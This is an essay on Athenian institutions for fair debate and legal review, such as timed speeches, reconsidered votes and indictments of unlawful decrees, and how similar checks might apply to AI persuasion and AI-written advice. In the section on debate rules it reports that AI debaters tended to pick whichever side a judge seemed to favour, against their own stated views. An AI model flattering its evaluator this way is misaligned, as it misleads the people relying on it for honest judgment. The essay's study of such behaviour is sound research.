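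**A right to amend** has the strongest evidence. In the main 2024 experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have valued it more because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, then ranked statements that took the criticisms into account alongside statements from a version of the machine that had not seen them. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms. The machine still wrote every revision, so participants could ask for changes but not make them.

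## Requiring opposition and limiting speaking time

Voters can be asked a fairly worded question and still hear only one side of the argument. Athenian courts prevented this by giving both sides equal time to speak. The Assembly had no such rule. Anyone could oppose a proposal, but nobody had to, and its supporters could speak for as long as the crowd tolerated them.

### The water clock

The courts timed speeches with a clay pot that drained through a spout near its base. Archaeologists found one near the Council's meeting house, in a well that went out of use around 400 BC. Young explains in *An Athenian Clepsydra* that it holds 6.4 litres, or two *choes*, the unit in which the courts measured speaking time. A hole below the rim let out excess water, so the pot always started at the same level. In a test it took about six minutes to empty. The stream weakened and fell closer to the pot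 as the water ran low, so the speaker and the jurors could see that time was nearly up.

Courts gave larger cases more water. According to Aristotle, each side in a private suit over more than 5,000 drachmas had ten *choes* for its first speech and three for its second. In a suit over less than 1,000 drachmas, each side had five and two. If later pots ran at the same rate as this one, that came to 39 minutes a side in the largest suits and 21 in the smallest. Courts chose the timekeeper by lot on the day of the trial so that nobody could tamper with the clock in advance. He stopped the flow while the clerk read out a law or a witness's statement.

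A public trial that could end in death or exile took a whole day, and a water clock timed the speeches. Aeschines told one jury that the first share of the water went to the prosecutor, the second to the defendant and the third to the question of the penalty. In these trials the timekeeper did not stop the clock for the reading of documents, so a speaker who quoted many laws had less time to argue, but both sides got the same total time.

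Equal time did not make the contest equal, since a litigant could hire a speechwriter or give part of his time to a friend (Bers and Lanni 2003, *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*). Plato doubted that anyone was clever enough to teach jurors the truth in the short time the water clock allowed. But the clock ensured that jurors heard a reply before they voted, and that neither side could win by wearing them out.

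### The open platform of the Assembly

In a passage quoted by Free Speech History, Aeschines said that the Assembly's herald welcomed tradesmen to the platform as warmly as the descendants of generals. The herald's invitation gave every citizen the right to oppose a proposal, but nobody was assigned to do so. If every speaker was in favour, the citizens voted without hearing the case against it.

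One-sided advice would have mattered less if the citizens had discussed the question among themselves, but Cammack (2020), in *Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies*, questions whether assemblies deliberated through conversation. She argues that the Greeks usually said the audience deliberated, meaning that the listeners made up their minds. Speakers, in a line quoted by the blog Equality by Lot, "did not deliberate but advised those who did". If she is right, a listener who heard advice from only one side could weigh it only against what he already knew.

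The crowd could also limit speeches by heckling. In a speech opening translated on Perseus, however, Demosthenes asked the citizens to listen in silence, because a heckled speaker would stop to answer, prolonging the debate. Heckling also falls hardest on unpopular speakers, whereas the water clock ran at the same speed for everyone.

### The second vote on Mytilene

In 427 BC Athens put down a revolt by Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos. The furious Assembly voted to kill every adult man in the city and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order to Paches, the general there. By the next day, Thucydides writes, the Athenians were having second thoughts about so cruel a decision. Envoys from Mytilene and their Athenian supporters asked the authorities to reopen the question, and the authorities agreed because they saw that most citizens wanted this.

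Cleon, who had carried the first motion, objected to reopening the debate. He argued that delay helped the guilty because the injured party's anger weakened. He added that anyone who now spoke up for Mytilene must be either showing off or taking bribes.

Diodotus answered that haste and anger were most opposed to good advice. He set aside the question of guilt and argued from Athens' interests. If surrender meant death, the next city to revolt would hold out to the end, and Athens would pay for a long siege only to win a ruined town that couldn't pay tribute. He added that the ordinary people in the allied cities were on Athens' side, and a massacre would give them no reason to stay loyal.

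Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first. Its crew ate at their oars and slept in turns, and it arrived just after Paches had read the original order, as he was preparing to carry it out. On Cleon's motion, the Athenians still executed the more than one thousand men Paches had sent them as ringleaders.

Diodotus had also opposed the killing at the first meeting, and had lost. So an opposing speech was not enough on the day the citizens were angriest, and a similar debate between the same two men went the other way a day later. This is one of the best tests of delay in the Athenian record, but it is a single case. Thucydides also gives only the second day's speeches, in his own words, so we cannot tell whether Diodotus argued better the second time.

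No rule required the pause. It happened because Mytilene had envoys and friends in Athens, and because the officials were willing to reopen the question. By then the ship carrying the first order had sailed, and a headwind could have kept the second ship from arriving in time. A cooling-off period protects people only if nobody carries out the decision in the meantime.

### The vote for Sicily

Twelve years later the Athenians had more time to reconsider and a prominent opponent to listen to, but they still went ahead with an expedition to Sicily. Egesta, an allied city there, had asked for help in a local war. Its envoys brought sixty talents of silver, and Athens' own envoys incorrectly reported that Egesta had plenty more in its temples and treasury. The Assembly voted to send sixty ships under three generals, one of whom, Nicias, thought the expedition was a mistake.

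When the Assembly met again five days later to discuss equipment, Nicias questioned the expedition itself. He warned that Athens would leave enemies behind at home, and that Sicily was too large and too far away to hold even if Athens conquered it. In Thucydides' account, Nicias asked the chairman to take the vote again and assured him that breaking the law would do him no harm when so many people shared the blame. Some speakers agreed with Nicias, but most did not. Alcibiades, an ambitious younger general, described the Sicilian cities as a disorganised rabble that would come over to Athens one by one, and the crowd became keener on the expedition than before.

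Nicias then changed tactics. According to Thucydides, he described the huge force the expedition would need, hoping the cost would put people off. The citizens took this as expert advice on how to make the expedition safe. A man came forward and told him to stop making excuses and name a figure. Nicias reluctantly said at least a hundred warships and 5,000 heavy infantry, and the Assembly gave the generals full powers to raise what they thought best. The few who still disliked the plan kept quiet because they "feared to appear unpatriotic" if they raised their hands against it. The expedition went ahead, and Athens lost almost the entire force.

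Five days gave the citizens time to reconsider, but brought no better information about Egesta's money. Nicias said the money was more real in talk than anywhere else, but he had no proof. The citizens had needed only to calm down when they reconsidered Mytilene, but for Sicily they needed somebody to check the report about the money.

Nicias's opposition made the outcome worse, because Athens would have lost much less in a failed raid by sixty ships. His method was partly at fault, because his second speech hid what he wanted, so listeners could accept everything he said and still vote the other way.

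The show of hands put pressure on the doubters. Nicias had foreseen this and urged the older men not to let Alcibiades' supporters, who were sitting among them, shame them into voting for war. A secret ballot like the one in the courts would have let the doubters vote as they wished, though it would not have changed the result if Thucydides is right that there were few of them. But nobody could count the doubters who kept quiet, and each of them may have thought he was almost alone.

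Thucydides wrote all this knowing how the expedition ended. He blames the vote, but he also thinks the Athenians ruined their city by turning against Alcibiades, whose conduct of the war he admired, and giving command to others. The false report that the citizens relied on when they voted is therefore stronger evidence of a bad decision than the expedition's failure is.

### Holding an AI to human speed

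The contests between AI and human persuaders described earlier did not limit speaking time as the Athenian water clock did. The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a further 1,396 conversations in which the AI had to write about 51 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day to bring the average close to the debaters'.

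The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to an estimated 0.0, though the data are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point deficit to a 1.6-point lead.

The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. The conversations had as many exchanges as before, so people leaving early does not explain why the slower AI did worse. This is further evidence that the AI had won by saying more.

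A limit of this kind would not make a persuasive AI harmless. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by almost ten points. The researchers imposed both limits together, so the experiment cannot show whether the short messages or the slow replies reduced the AI's persuasiveness. The limits also did not favour true claims over false ones, so a system that makes a third as many claims can still get the same proportion wrong.

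The water clock also gave two rivals equal time in front of the same jury, whereas each participant in the experiment heard only one persuader and nobody replied. Even a slow chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, so a campaign that had to keep its bot to fifty words a message would still have a large advantage over one that relied on volunteers.

Slower messages might also give people time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left less room for this. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. But in the follow-up survey described earlier, the share of the effect that remained was at least as large for the AI as for the humans.

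### Whether opposing advisers help people find the truth

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of early tests. Debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise they often made little difference.

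Two recent studies are closer to politics because their judges already had beliefs about the subject. Each study compared debate to a single AI adviser that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it, true or false.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Over three rounds, they could question the advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics that few people know well, such as "mirror life", and recruited 507 people, who each took part only once. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

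| Study | Advisers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposing | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposing | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, the single adviser did the most harm to people who accepted the scientific consensus, talking them out of a correct answer in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% for the debate. Sceptics improved with either arrangement, and the debate's advantage among them was small and could have been due to chance.

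The gain in the second study looks larger but is less certain. The people who saw a debate started well below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, so they had more room to improve. The published percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the nine-point gap between the final scores could also be due to chance.

Both comparisons put the single adviser at a disadvantage by making it argue for a false answer about half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, a single adviser that told the truth more than about seven times in ten would have led judges to the right answer more often than the debate did, provided they trusted it exactly as much as they did in the experiment. Opposition is most valuable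 when listeners have little reason to trust the adviser, which is usually the case with a campaign's persuasion bot.

Both studies used claims with a right answer. An opposing adviser might help a voter decide whether a policy reduced crime, but these results cannot show whether it would also help the voter decide whether the policy was fair.

### Judges made of software

A regulator could not afford to pay people to judge millions of conversations, so it would help if cheap AI models could do it. The evidence on whether they can is mixed. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that the researchers had given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the human judges. But when Carro and colleagues tested AI judges without giving them beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to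 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

Carro and colleagues think debate mainly helps a judge who lacks information. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, and the small ones may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. The researchers did not vary the gap between judge and debater directly, so this is only a plausible explanation. For now, anyone who wants an AI to judge such debates should first test that model on questions with known answers.

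They also tried panels of judges. Human panels did best when votes were collected after the debate without discussion and confident judges were given more weight, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. When people discussed the debate and answered again, their accuracy did not improve. Athenian jurors also heard both sides and voted without formal discussion, but their votes counted equally.

In panels of three identical AI judges, an outnumbered judge gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one only 18% of the time, a problem Nicias would have recognised. In panels of seven drawn from different models, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using different models.

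### What each remedy would cost

The simplest remedy is to require an opposing adviser. After talking with a campaign's bot, a voter could see a reply from the other side, or from a system built to find weaknesses in what the bot said. The campaign should not choose the opponent, since it would have an incentive to pick a weak one.

The rules of a debate also affect its outcome. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four AI models debate moral and other subjective questions before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage because it could answer an argument that its opponent had not yet had a chance to defend. Having both sides write at the same time and swapping the order in which the judge reads their arguments removes most of this advantage. The models also tended to choose whichever side the judge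 seemed likely to favour, even when it conflicted with the view they had given before. This is a form of flattery, so a designer who wants real opposition has to assign the sides.

The main harm of requiring opposition is to listeners whose first adviser was right. Based on figures from the COVID-19 study, people with a single adviser that is right nine times in ten would reach the correct answer about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. So it would be a mistake to make a health department's chatbot argue against its own vaccination advice. Reading a second adviser's argument also takes time, and many questions have more than two sides. Participants in the experiments were paid to hear both sides, but a voter can stop reading after the first.

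Caps on the length and speed of messages are easier to enforce on a company's own service, because software can count words and delay replies. They would not bind a campaign running an open model on its own computers. A campaign could also get round a cap on each message by sending more messages, so a rule would need to limit the whole conversation, as the water clock limited a whole speech.

A cap also takes away useful information. Someone who asks a general assistant to explain a pension reform may need all 294 words, and participants in the British experiment felt they learned less from the capped AI. A better rule might limit only what a persuasion bot sends unprompted and let voters ask for more, but nobody has tested whether that rule would still make the bot less persuasive. Participants also rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like, so a cap could make it harder for voters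 to tell that they are talking to an AI.

A cooling-off period could mean banning campaign bots before a vote. In the 2025 British experiments, less than half of the AI's effect remained after a month, so a month-long ban would remove much of its influence. But the ban would apply when voters are paying most attention, and it would also block bots that were correcting false claims a rival made late in the campaign. In the United States, it would probably face a free-speech challenge. A ban of a few days would be easier to defend but would reduce the bots' influence less.

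A council or parliament can delay a decision more easily than a whole electorate can. A council that had relied on an AI-written summary of residents' comments could hold a second vote before spending any money. Some decisions cannot wait, as the political theorist Matthew Landauer points out in an interview with Fitch. If the decision can wait, the council should have somebody independent compare the summary with the comments before the second vote. The Athenians had five days before their second meeting about Sicily, but nobody obtained a reliable count of Egesta's money in that time.

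## Reviewing a proposal after it is made

The Athenians reconsidered their decision on the killing at Mytilene only because their officials agreed to hold another debate. By 415 BCE any citizen could force the city to reconsider a decree by prosecuting the man who had proposed it. This prosecution, the indictment for an unlawful proposal (*graphe paranomon*), took the decree to a popular court, which could cancel it and punish the proposer. Speakers faced no audit just for speaking, but a court could punish them for a motion they had proposed in their own name.

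### How an indictment worked

The prosecutor began by objecting under oath in the Council or the Assembly, before or after the Assembly had passed the decree. Giannadaki's *The Time Limit (Prothesmia) in the Graphe Paranomon* (2014) explains that this oath suspended the proposal until a court had decided the case. The Assembly could not vote on it, or, if it had already passed, nobody could carry it out. The prosecutor then gave a written charge to the *thesmothetai*, six of the nine archons. According to Canevaro's *Athenian Constitutionalism*, the charge had to name the laws that the decree broke and include their texts. At the trial, prosecutors usually displayed the decree next to the law so that the jurors could compare them.

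At least 501 jurors heard the case. If they convicted the proposer, the decree was void, and each side spoke again to suggest a penalty. Known fines range from 25 drachmas to 60,000 (ten talents). A man with three convictions lost his citizen rights. The historian Diodorus says this happened to Demades, whose artful decree had kept Demosthenes out of Alexander's hands. In 322 the Athenians needed Demades to negotiate with Macedon, so they restored his rights.

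Only the man who proposed a decree could be indicted for it. In the early 340s Demosthenes told the Assembly that Athens needed its surplus revenue for the war against Philip, but said he was not formally proposing this. Apollodorus did propose it, in a decree that let the Assembly choose whether the surplus went to the army or the festival fund. The Assembly reportedly voted unanimously for the army. Stephanus then indicted Apollodorus, and the court cancelled the decree. Stephanus asked for a fine of fifteen talents, and the jurors set it at one.

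Scholars disagree about how long a proposer remained at risk of punishment. An ancient introduction to one of Demosthenes' speeches says that the proposer of a law or a decree could not be punished after a year. Carawan (2019), in *How the "Crown Case" Came to Trial and Why*, thinks this is a mistake and that the limit applied only to laws. Giannadaki defends the introduction's claim with a case from 361, when an Athenian decree frightened off Miltocythes, a rebel in Thrace who had asked Athens for help. The Athenians later put their general on trial for the failure, but by then it was too late to prosecute the decree's author.

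That case is good evidence that there was a limit. The length of one year is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the Athenians are unlikely to have kept the proposer of a temporary decree open to punishment for longer than the proposer of a permanent law. Apparently only the charge had to be brought within the year, and the trial could come much later. If nobody brought a charge in that time, a court could still cancel the decree but could not punish its proposer. This protected anyone whose bad advice took more than a year to go wrong. The Sicilian expedition, for example, sailed two years before its final defeat.

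### Whether a decree had to break a law

No law setting out the grounds for conviction survives, so historians have to infer them from the speeches. Yunis (1988), in *Law, Politics, and the Graphe Paranomon in Fourth-Century Athens*, argues that a prosecutor had to show both that the decree broke a law and that it was bad for the city. If the decree honoured someone, the prosecutor would also argue that the man did not deserve it. Demosthenes announced all three arguments at the start of *Against Aristocrates*, a speech he wrote for the prosecutor of a decree in favour of the mercenary commander Charidemus. Prosecutors in four other cases about honours followed the same pattern.

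Other scholars weigh the legal and political arguments differently. The legal historian Hans Julius Wolff thought the court's proper job was to check decrees against the laws, and that political arguments were an abuse of the procedure. Hansen thinks the courts gradually came to accept that a decree was unlawful merely because it was undesirable, which would have left every decree open to attack. Canevaro, who is closer to Wolff, argues that the Athenians designed the procedure as a legal review, however litigants later used it, and he finds Yunis's line between legal and political arguments somewhat arbitrary.

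Yunis is probably right that a prosecutor needed a legal argument, because no known prosecutor tried to do without one. It is harder to show that he also needed a political argument, since any sensible advocate would add one if he could. The best evidence that he did is a case the prosecutor lost. After Philip defeated Athens at Chaeronea in 338, Hypereides carried an emergency decree to free slaves, recall exiles and restore rights to men who had lost them. His prosecutor, Aristogeiton, asked whether he had read the laws that forbade this. Hypereides replied that he could not, because Macedonian weapons were in the way. The jury acquitted him even though he had practically admitted breaking the law.

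The jurors therefore had to answer two questions with a single vote. A defendant with a weak legal case could spend his speech arguing that his proposal was good for the city, and a prosecutor with an unpopular cause could present himself as a defender of the law.

### What the known cases show

Historians know of 35 of these indictments between 403 and 322. Lyttkens and colleagues compare them with the 666 decrees of the period whose subject is known:

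| Subject | Known decrees | Known indictments |
|---|---|---|
| Honours and citizenship | 362 | 18 |
| War and foreign policy | 192 | 4 |
| Finance and public works | 17 | 5 |
| Religion and festivals | 35 | 0 |
| Other | 60 | 8 |

These figures are probably not representative, because the two columns come from different kinds of evidence. Taken at face value, they would mean that the courts spent half their time reviewing honours and hardly any reviewing decisions about war. About 70% of the decrees survive on stone, where honours are over-represented, while almost all the indictments are known from literature. Later copyists preserved the speeches of famous enemies because they liked a clash of personalities, and they had less interest in an obscure citizen's dispute about a tax.

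Hansen guesses that the courts tried about one such case a month. Lyttkens and colleagues take that to mean roughly 800 trials over the whole period. The 35 known cases would be less than 5% of that total. Hansen also estimates that the Assembly passed about 30,000 decrees in those years. By these two rough figures, the courts would have reviewed about one decree in forty.

The count also understates how often the courts dealt with foreign policy. Yunis points out that the Athenians treated a verdict on honours for a politician as a decision about his policy. A prosecutor who challenged a crown for Demosthenes was attacking his policy of war against Philip, but the table lists the case under honours.

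Lyttkens and colleagues suggest another reason why politicians challenged honours in court. In their view, most jurors cared little whether a benefactor got a crown, so they would vote for whichever politician they preferred. A trial about honours therefore worked like an opinion poll, from which both politicians learned who would win a fight over something important. No ancient source describes anyone using the courts this way, and rivalry would explain the cases just as well, since a rival's honours were an obvious thing to attack.

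### The prosecutor's gamble

Athens had no public prosecutor, so a volunteer had to bring the case. If he won less than a fifth of the votes, he owed the city 1,000 drachmas, which was between 400 and 667 days' wages at 1.5 to 2.5 drachmas a day. With 501 jurors, he needed 101 votes to avoid the fine.

He also lost the right to prosecute, although scholars disagree about how much of it. Hansen thinks he lost only the right to bring the same kind of case again. Harris (2019) argues in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases* that the prosecutor could never again bring any public prosecution. Harris's view fits a speech in which Apollodorus says that defeat would stop him from ever bringing another.

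How dangerous this was depended on how much support the prosecutor had before he opened his mouth. Lyttkens and colleagues imagine that each of the year's 6,000 jurors already favours one of two politicians, and that a lottery picks 501 of them. They calculate that a man with the support of 51% of the pool would win 68% of the time. The same method gives the risk of the fine:

| Share of the pool that favours the prosecutor | Chance of the fine | Chance of winning |
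|---|---|---|
| 15% | Almost certain | Practically none |
| 20% | About even | Practically none |
| 25% | Less than 0.5% | Practically none |
| 49% | Practically none | 32% |
| 55% | Practically none | 99% |

A politician with a quarter of the jurors behind him could prosecute with almost no fear of the 1,000-drachma fine, even though he had no real hope of winning. The fine mainly deterred people with hardly any following, and it deterred the poor more than the rich. It would have ruined a labourer, but Demosthenes once gave the city ten times that amount of his own money for its walls.

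The Athenians needed a rule like this because anyone could suspend a decree just by swearing an oath. A sycophant, their word for a man who prosecuted for profit or out of malice, could threaten a case and take a payment to drop it. Hypereides accused a prosecutor named Diondas of bringing many charges to extort money and rarely risking a trial. In *Against Aristogeiton I*, a speech that survives under Demosthenes' name but may not be his, the speaker says that Aristogeiton had indicted him seven times while in the pay of Philip's agents. In theory, a prosecutor who dropped his case also owed 1,000 drachmas, but Carawan thinks the Athenians seldom enforced the penalties for reckless prosecution.

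Prosecutors could also take money from the other side to drop a case. In *Against Leptines*, a speech against a law, Demosthenes hints that the law's author had persuaded or paid earlier prosecutors to give up.

Still, without sycophants, Athens might have had too few prosecutors. Reading other men's decrees for illegal clauses was tedious, and ordinary citizens had little to gain from it. Aristogeiton did enough of it to earn the nickname "watchdog of the democracy". Yunis calls such men a necessary evil and thinks the Athenians knowingly tolerated them. Demosthenes complained that Philip could act at once while Athenian policy had to get past sycophants and indictments. A higher fine would have stopped some blackmail but also left more of the reviewing to rich politicians with grudges.

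### The trial of Ctesiphon

The most famous of these cases began after Chaeronea, when Demosthenes' tribe elected him to a board that was strengthening the city's defences. He received ten talents of public money to repair a wall and added 10,000 drachmas of his own. Early in 336 Ctesiphon proposed in the Council that the city give Demosthenes a gold crown and announce it in the theatre of Dionysus. The decree praised his gift and said that he always spoke and acted in the best interests of the people.

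Aeschines swore an objection before the Assembly could vote, but the case did not come to trial for six years. During that time Philip was murdered, and his son Alexander destroyed Thebes and invaded the Persian empire.

The case came to court in 330, and historians disagree about who revived it. Harris thinks Aeschines saw his chance after Alexander crushed the Persian king at Gaugamela in 331, which made a career of opposing Macedon look foolish. Carawan thinks Demosthenes' friends forced the trial because they feared Alexander would demand that Athens surrender Demosthenes. In Carawan's account, they revived the old proposal as a show of support, and the Assembly set a special penalty for Aeschines if he failed. As evidence, Carawan cites Aeschines' complaint that somebody had rigged the selection of presiding officials. Harris replies that the proposal had never expired, so nobody had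 to revive it, and that the ordinary penalty explains everything Demosthenes says about the risk to Aeschines. Harris's account is easier to accept because it does not require a debate in the Assembly that neither speaker mentions.

Aeschines made three charges:

- **The audit.** A law forbade the city to crown an official who had not yet passed his audit, and Demosthenes had still been in office when Ctesiphon made the proposal.
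- **The theatre.** Another law forbade the announcement of such crowns in the theatre.
- **The praise.** The laws forbade false statements in decrees, and it was false that Demosthenes had served the people well.

Demosthenes answered the first charge by saying that he owed the city an account of the ten talents he managed in office, but not of money he had given it. He had the clerk read out earlier decrees that crowned officials while they were still in office for their generosity. He answered the second charge by saying that the law allowed an announcement in the theatre if the Assembly voted for one.

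Wolff thought Demosthenes had no legal case, and Yunis thinks his reply is more bluster than argument. Harris disagrees, at least about the audit. Several inscriptions record crowns of the kind Demosthenes described, which suggests that the Athenians normally read the law as he did. But Ctesiphon had also praised Demosthenes' service in general, and that praise was harder to defend as thanks for a gift.

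The third charge decided the trial. Yunis calls it a legal fiction because Aeschines could not produce a law that banned false praise, but it let him put Demosthenes' whole career before the jury. Editors divide Aeschines' speech into numbered sections, of which 40 cover his legal argument and 128 cover his attack on Demosthenes' record.

Demosthenes was glad to argue about his record. Ctesiphon was formally the defendant, and Demosthenes spoke in his support. In *On the Crown*, Demosthenes told the jurors that the case concerned him just as much, and that the charges forced him to talk about himself. By Yunis's division of the speech, he spent 16 sections on the laws and 232 on his record. He placed the legal reply in the middle, between two long accounts of what he had done for Athens.

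Demosthenes argued that Athens had been right to resist Philip, even if everyone had known it would lose. Many of the jurors must have voted for that war or fought in it, so a vote against crowning him would have meant that they had been wrong too. He also blamed Aeschines for Philip's successes and called him a hired traitor.

Demosthenes then used his earlier trials as evidence. He said his enemies had once prosecuted him "every day" and the jurors had acquitted him each time. In *On the Crown* he tells them that "your verdict implied approval of my policy". One of those verdicts came in a very similar case. In 338 Hypereides had proposed a crown for Demosthenes in almost the same words as the proposal now on trial. Diondas blocked it, and when the case came to trial four years later he won less than a fifth of the votes. Hypereides had asked that jury to imagine what Philip would have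 done to him and his friends for opposing Macedon, and to consider whether an Athenian court should punish them for the same thing. Demosthenes now asked why Aeschines had not prosecuted the earlier proposal if he cared so much about the law.

Aeschines had anticipated some of this. He complained that in Athenian courts "the prosecutor becomes defendant and the defendant prosecutes", and that jurors were thinking about something else while an illegal decree was read to them. His warning was fair, although he himself had spent most of his speech on Demosthenes' career and had once ruined Timarchus with gossip.

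The jury acquitted Ctesiphon, and Demosthenes got his crown. Aeschines got less than a fifth of the votes. He left Athens, apparently without paying the fine, and later writers say he settled in Rhodes.

Harris gives good reasons to doubt that Aeschines was right about the law, so it is not clear that eloquence beat the law. The court still did a poor job of review. By 330 Demosthenes had long since passed his audits, so it no longer mattered much whether the city could crown him before he passed them. The jurors in effect had to judge twenty years of foreign policy in one day, and they were the same public that Demosthenes had been persuading throughout those years.

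### How litigants misled the reviewers

Prosecutors could also mislead a jury. The decree that Demosthenes attacked in *Against Aristocrates* made anyone who killed Charidemus liable to seizure anywhere in the allies' territory. Harris explains that the word for seizure normally meant extradition, so the killer would have been sent to Athens for trial. But the prosecution told the jurors that the killer's captors could torture him or hold him for ransom. The prosecution also argued that the decree was illegal because it applied to one man, but the rule it cited covered only laws, not decrees. If that argument had been sound, every grant of citizenship would have been illegal too.

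The jurors had no judge to correct either point. They could hear the text of a law, but they depended on the two rivals to tell them what it meant. In *Against Aristocrates*, the prosecutor also complains that jurors acquitted obviously guilty men in return for "one or two pleasantries" or because a few of their friends asked, and that they set a fine of 25 drachmas when they did convict. He had a reason to shame the jurors, because he wanted a conviction, but he must have thought the complaint would sound familiar.

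Aristophon was a leading politician of the first half of the fourth century. According to a translator's note to *On the Trierarchic Crown*, Aeschines says that Aristophon used to boast of 75 acquittals on charges of making unlawful proposals. Aeschines contrasted him with Cephalus, an older politician who was proud that nobody had ever indicted him.

The number is hard to believe. If there were about 800 such trials in the whole period, Aristophon would have been the defendant in nearly one in ten. Even with a 90% chance of acquittal each time, his chance of winning all 75 would have been less than 1 in 2,500. Kucharski (2021), in *Hyperides and Aristophon*, treats the story as an anecdote. Hypereides boasted that Aristophon had escaped conviction by only two votes when he prosecuted him. A later commentator on Aeschines says that Hypereides got him convicted, but Kucharski thinks a copyist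 garbled a phrase meaning "almost convicted". Kucharski also thinks the trial was probably an impeachment.

Even if the true figure was ten, the boast suggests that a prominent speaker could treat these trials as a normal part of his career. It doesn't show that the jurors were easily fooled, because Aristophon's enemies may have brought weak cases. The one-fifth rule did little to discourage such cases from prosecutors with a reasonable following.

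### Whether review made Athens more stable

Some scholars think the courts greatly benefited the city, whatever happened in individual trials. Carugati and Ober (2023), in *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413-403 BCE)*, argue that the fifth-century democracy had a basic flaw in that nothing could bind the Assembly. It could reverse any decision by a simple majority at its next meeting, so nobody could rely on its promises. After the disaster in Sicily, rich Athenians feared that the Assembly would take their property to pay for the war, and some turned to oligarchy.

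The indictment already existed, but Carugati and Ober call it futile in this period. In 411 an official board had it suspended, and an Assembly held outside the city walls then handed power to four hundred oligarchs. In 406 a prosecutor withdrew an indictment under threat.

When the Athenians rebuilt the system after the civil war, they finished collecting and republishing their laws and ruled that no decree could override a law. Separate boards now made the laws, but they could meet only when the Assembly called them. Citizens could also prosecute anyone who proposed an unsuitable law, although only six such cases are known. To change a basic rule, the Assembly therefore had to go through several stages, and if a decree bypassed them, any opponent had grounds for an indictment. The restored democracy lasted about eighty years, until Macedon ended it in 322.

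Lyttkens and colleagues also argue that the courts made policy more predictable. Different citizens attended each Assembly, so a policy might pass at one meeting and fail at the next. The courts drew their jurors from the same pool of 6,000 men for a whole year. After a few trials, politicians would know who had the jurors' support, and those without it would have little reason to propose policies that a rival could have struck down. A new policy needed the Assembly's approval and, if anyone challenged it, a court's as well.

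The eighty years of calm after the reforms are weaker evidence for the reforms than they seem. The earlier democracy, with the flaw that Carugati and Ober describe, had lasted nearly a century before it fell in 411. It collapsed again in 404 when a victorious Spartan general surrounded the Assembly with soldiers, and no rule about decrees would have stopped him. The democracy did survive serious defeats in the fourth century, but after one of them, at Chaeronea, Philip chose to leave it in place. The oligarchs had also discredited themselves by murdering and robbing their fellow citizens, as Carugati and Ober stress. Because Athens is only one case, nobody can tell how much of the later calm came from the reforms and how much from the memory of the oligarchs' violence.

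A weakness of the predictability argument is that it assumes jurors had made up their minds before the trial. In the model, a politician supported by 45% of the pool loses about 99% of the time, and one supported by 55% wins about 99% of the time. If a good speech could win over one juror in ten, it could turn a near-certain defeat into a near-certain victory. Aeschines' results suggest that opinion could change a lot. In 343 a jury acquitted him by thirty votes, but thirteen years later he won less than a fifth of another jury's votes against the same opponent.

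If the model is right, it also means that a politician who controlled the courts could block his rivals' good proposals as easily as their bad ones. The trial of Apollodorus may be an example. The court stopped Athens from spending its surplus on the army just as Philip was attacking its ally Olynthus, and this may have contributed to the city's fall in 348. But the ruling also upheld the laws on public money, which Apollodorus had probably tried to get round when he should have asked for their repeal, as Demosthenes was recommending at the time.

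The indictment could have calmed Athenian politics even if the juries were no wiser than the Assembly. Yunis and Hansen both observe that it let a politician who had lost in the Assembly fight the decision in court. He could do this publicly and without violence, whereas in 411 the losing side had used assassins.

### Reviewing decisions shaped by AI advice

A town council that voted for a housing plan on the advice of an AI system could set up a similar review. The reviewers would first need a record of the advice. An Athenian jury had the text of the decree but no transcript of the speeches that persuaded people to vote for it, and in 330 Aeschines and Demosthenes were still arguing about what each had said in 346. The council should keep the whole conversation, the system's instructions and a note of the model version it used.

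Somebody outside the majority would also need the power to suspend the plan. The hearing would need a deadline, so that an objector could not delay a case for six years as Aeschines did. AI makes objections very easy to write, so the council would need a version of the one-fifth rule. A temporary ban on further objections would be fairer than a fine, which rich developers could afford and most residents could not.

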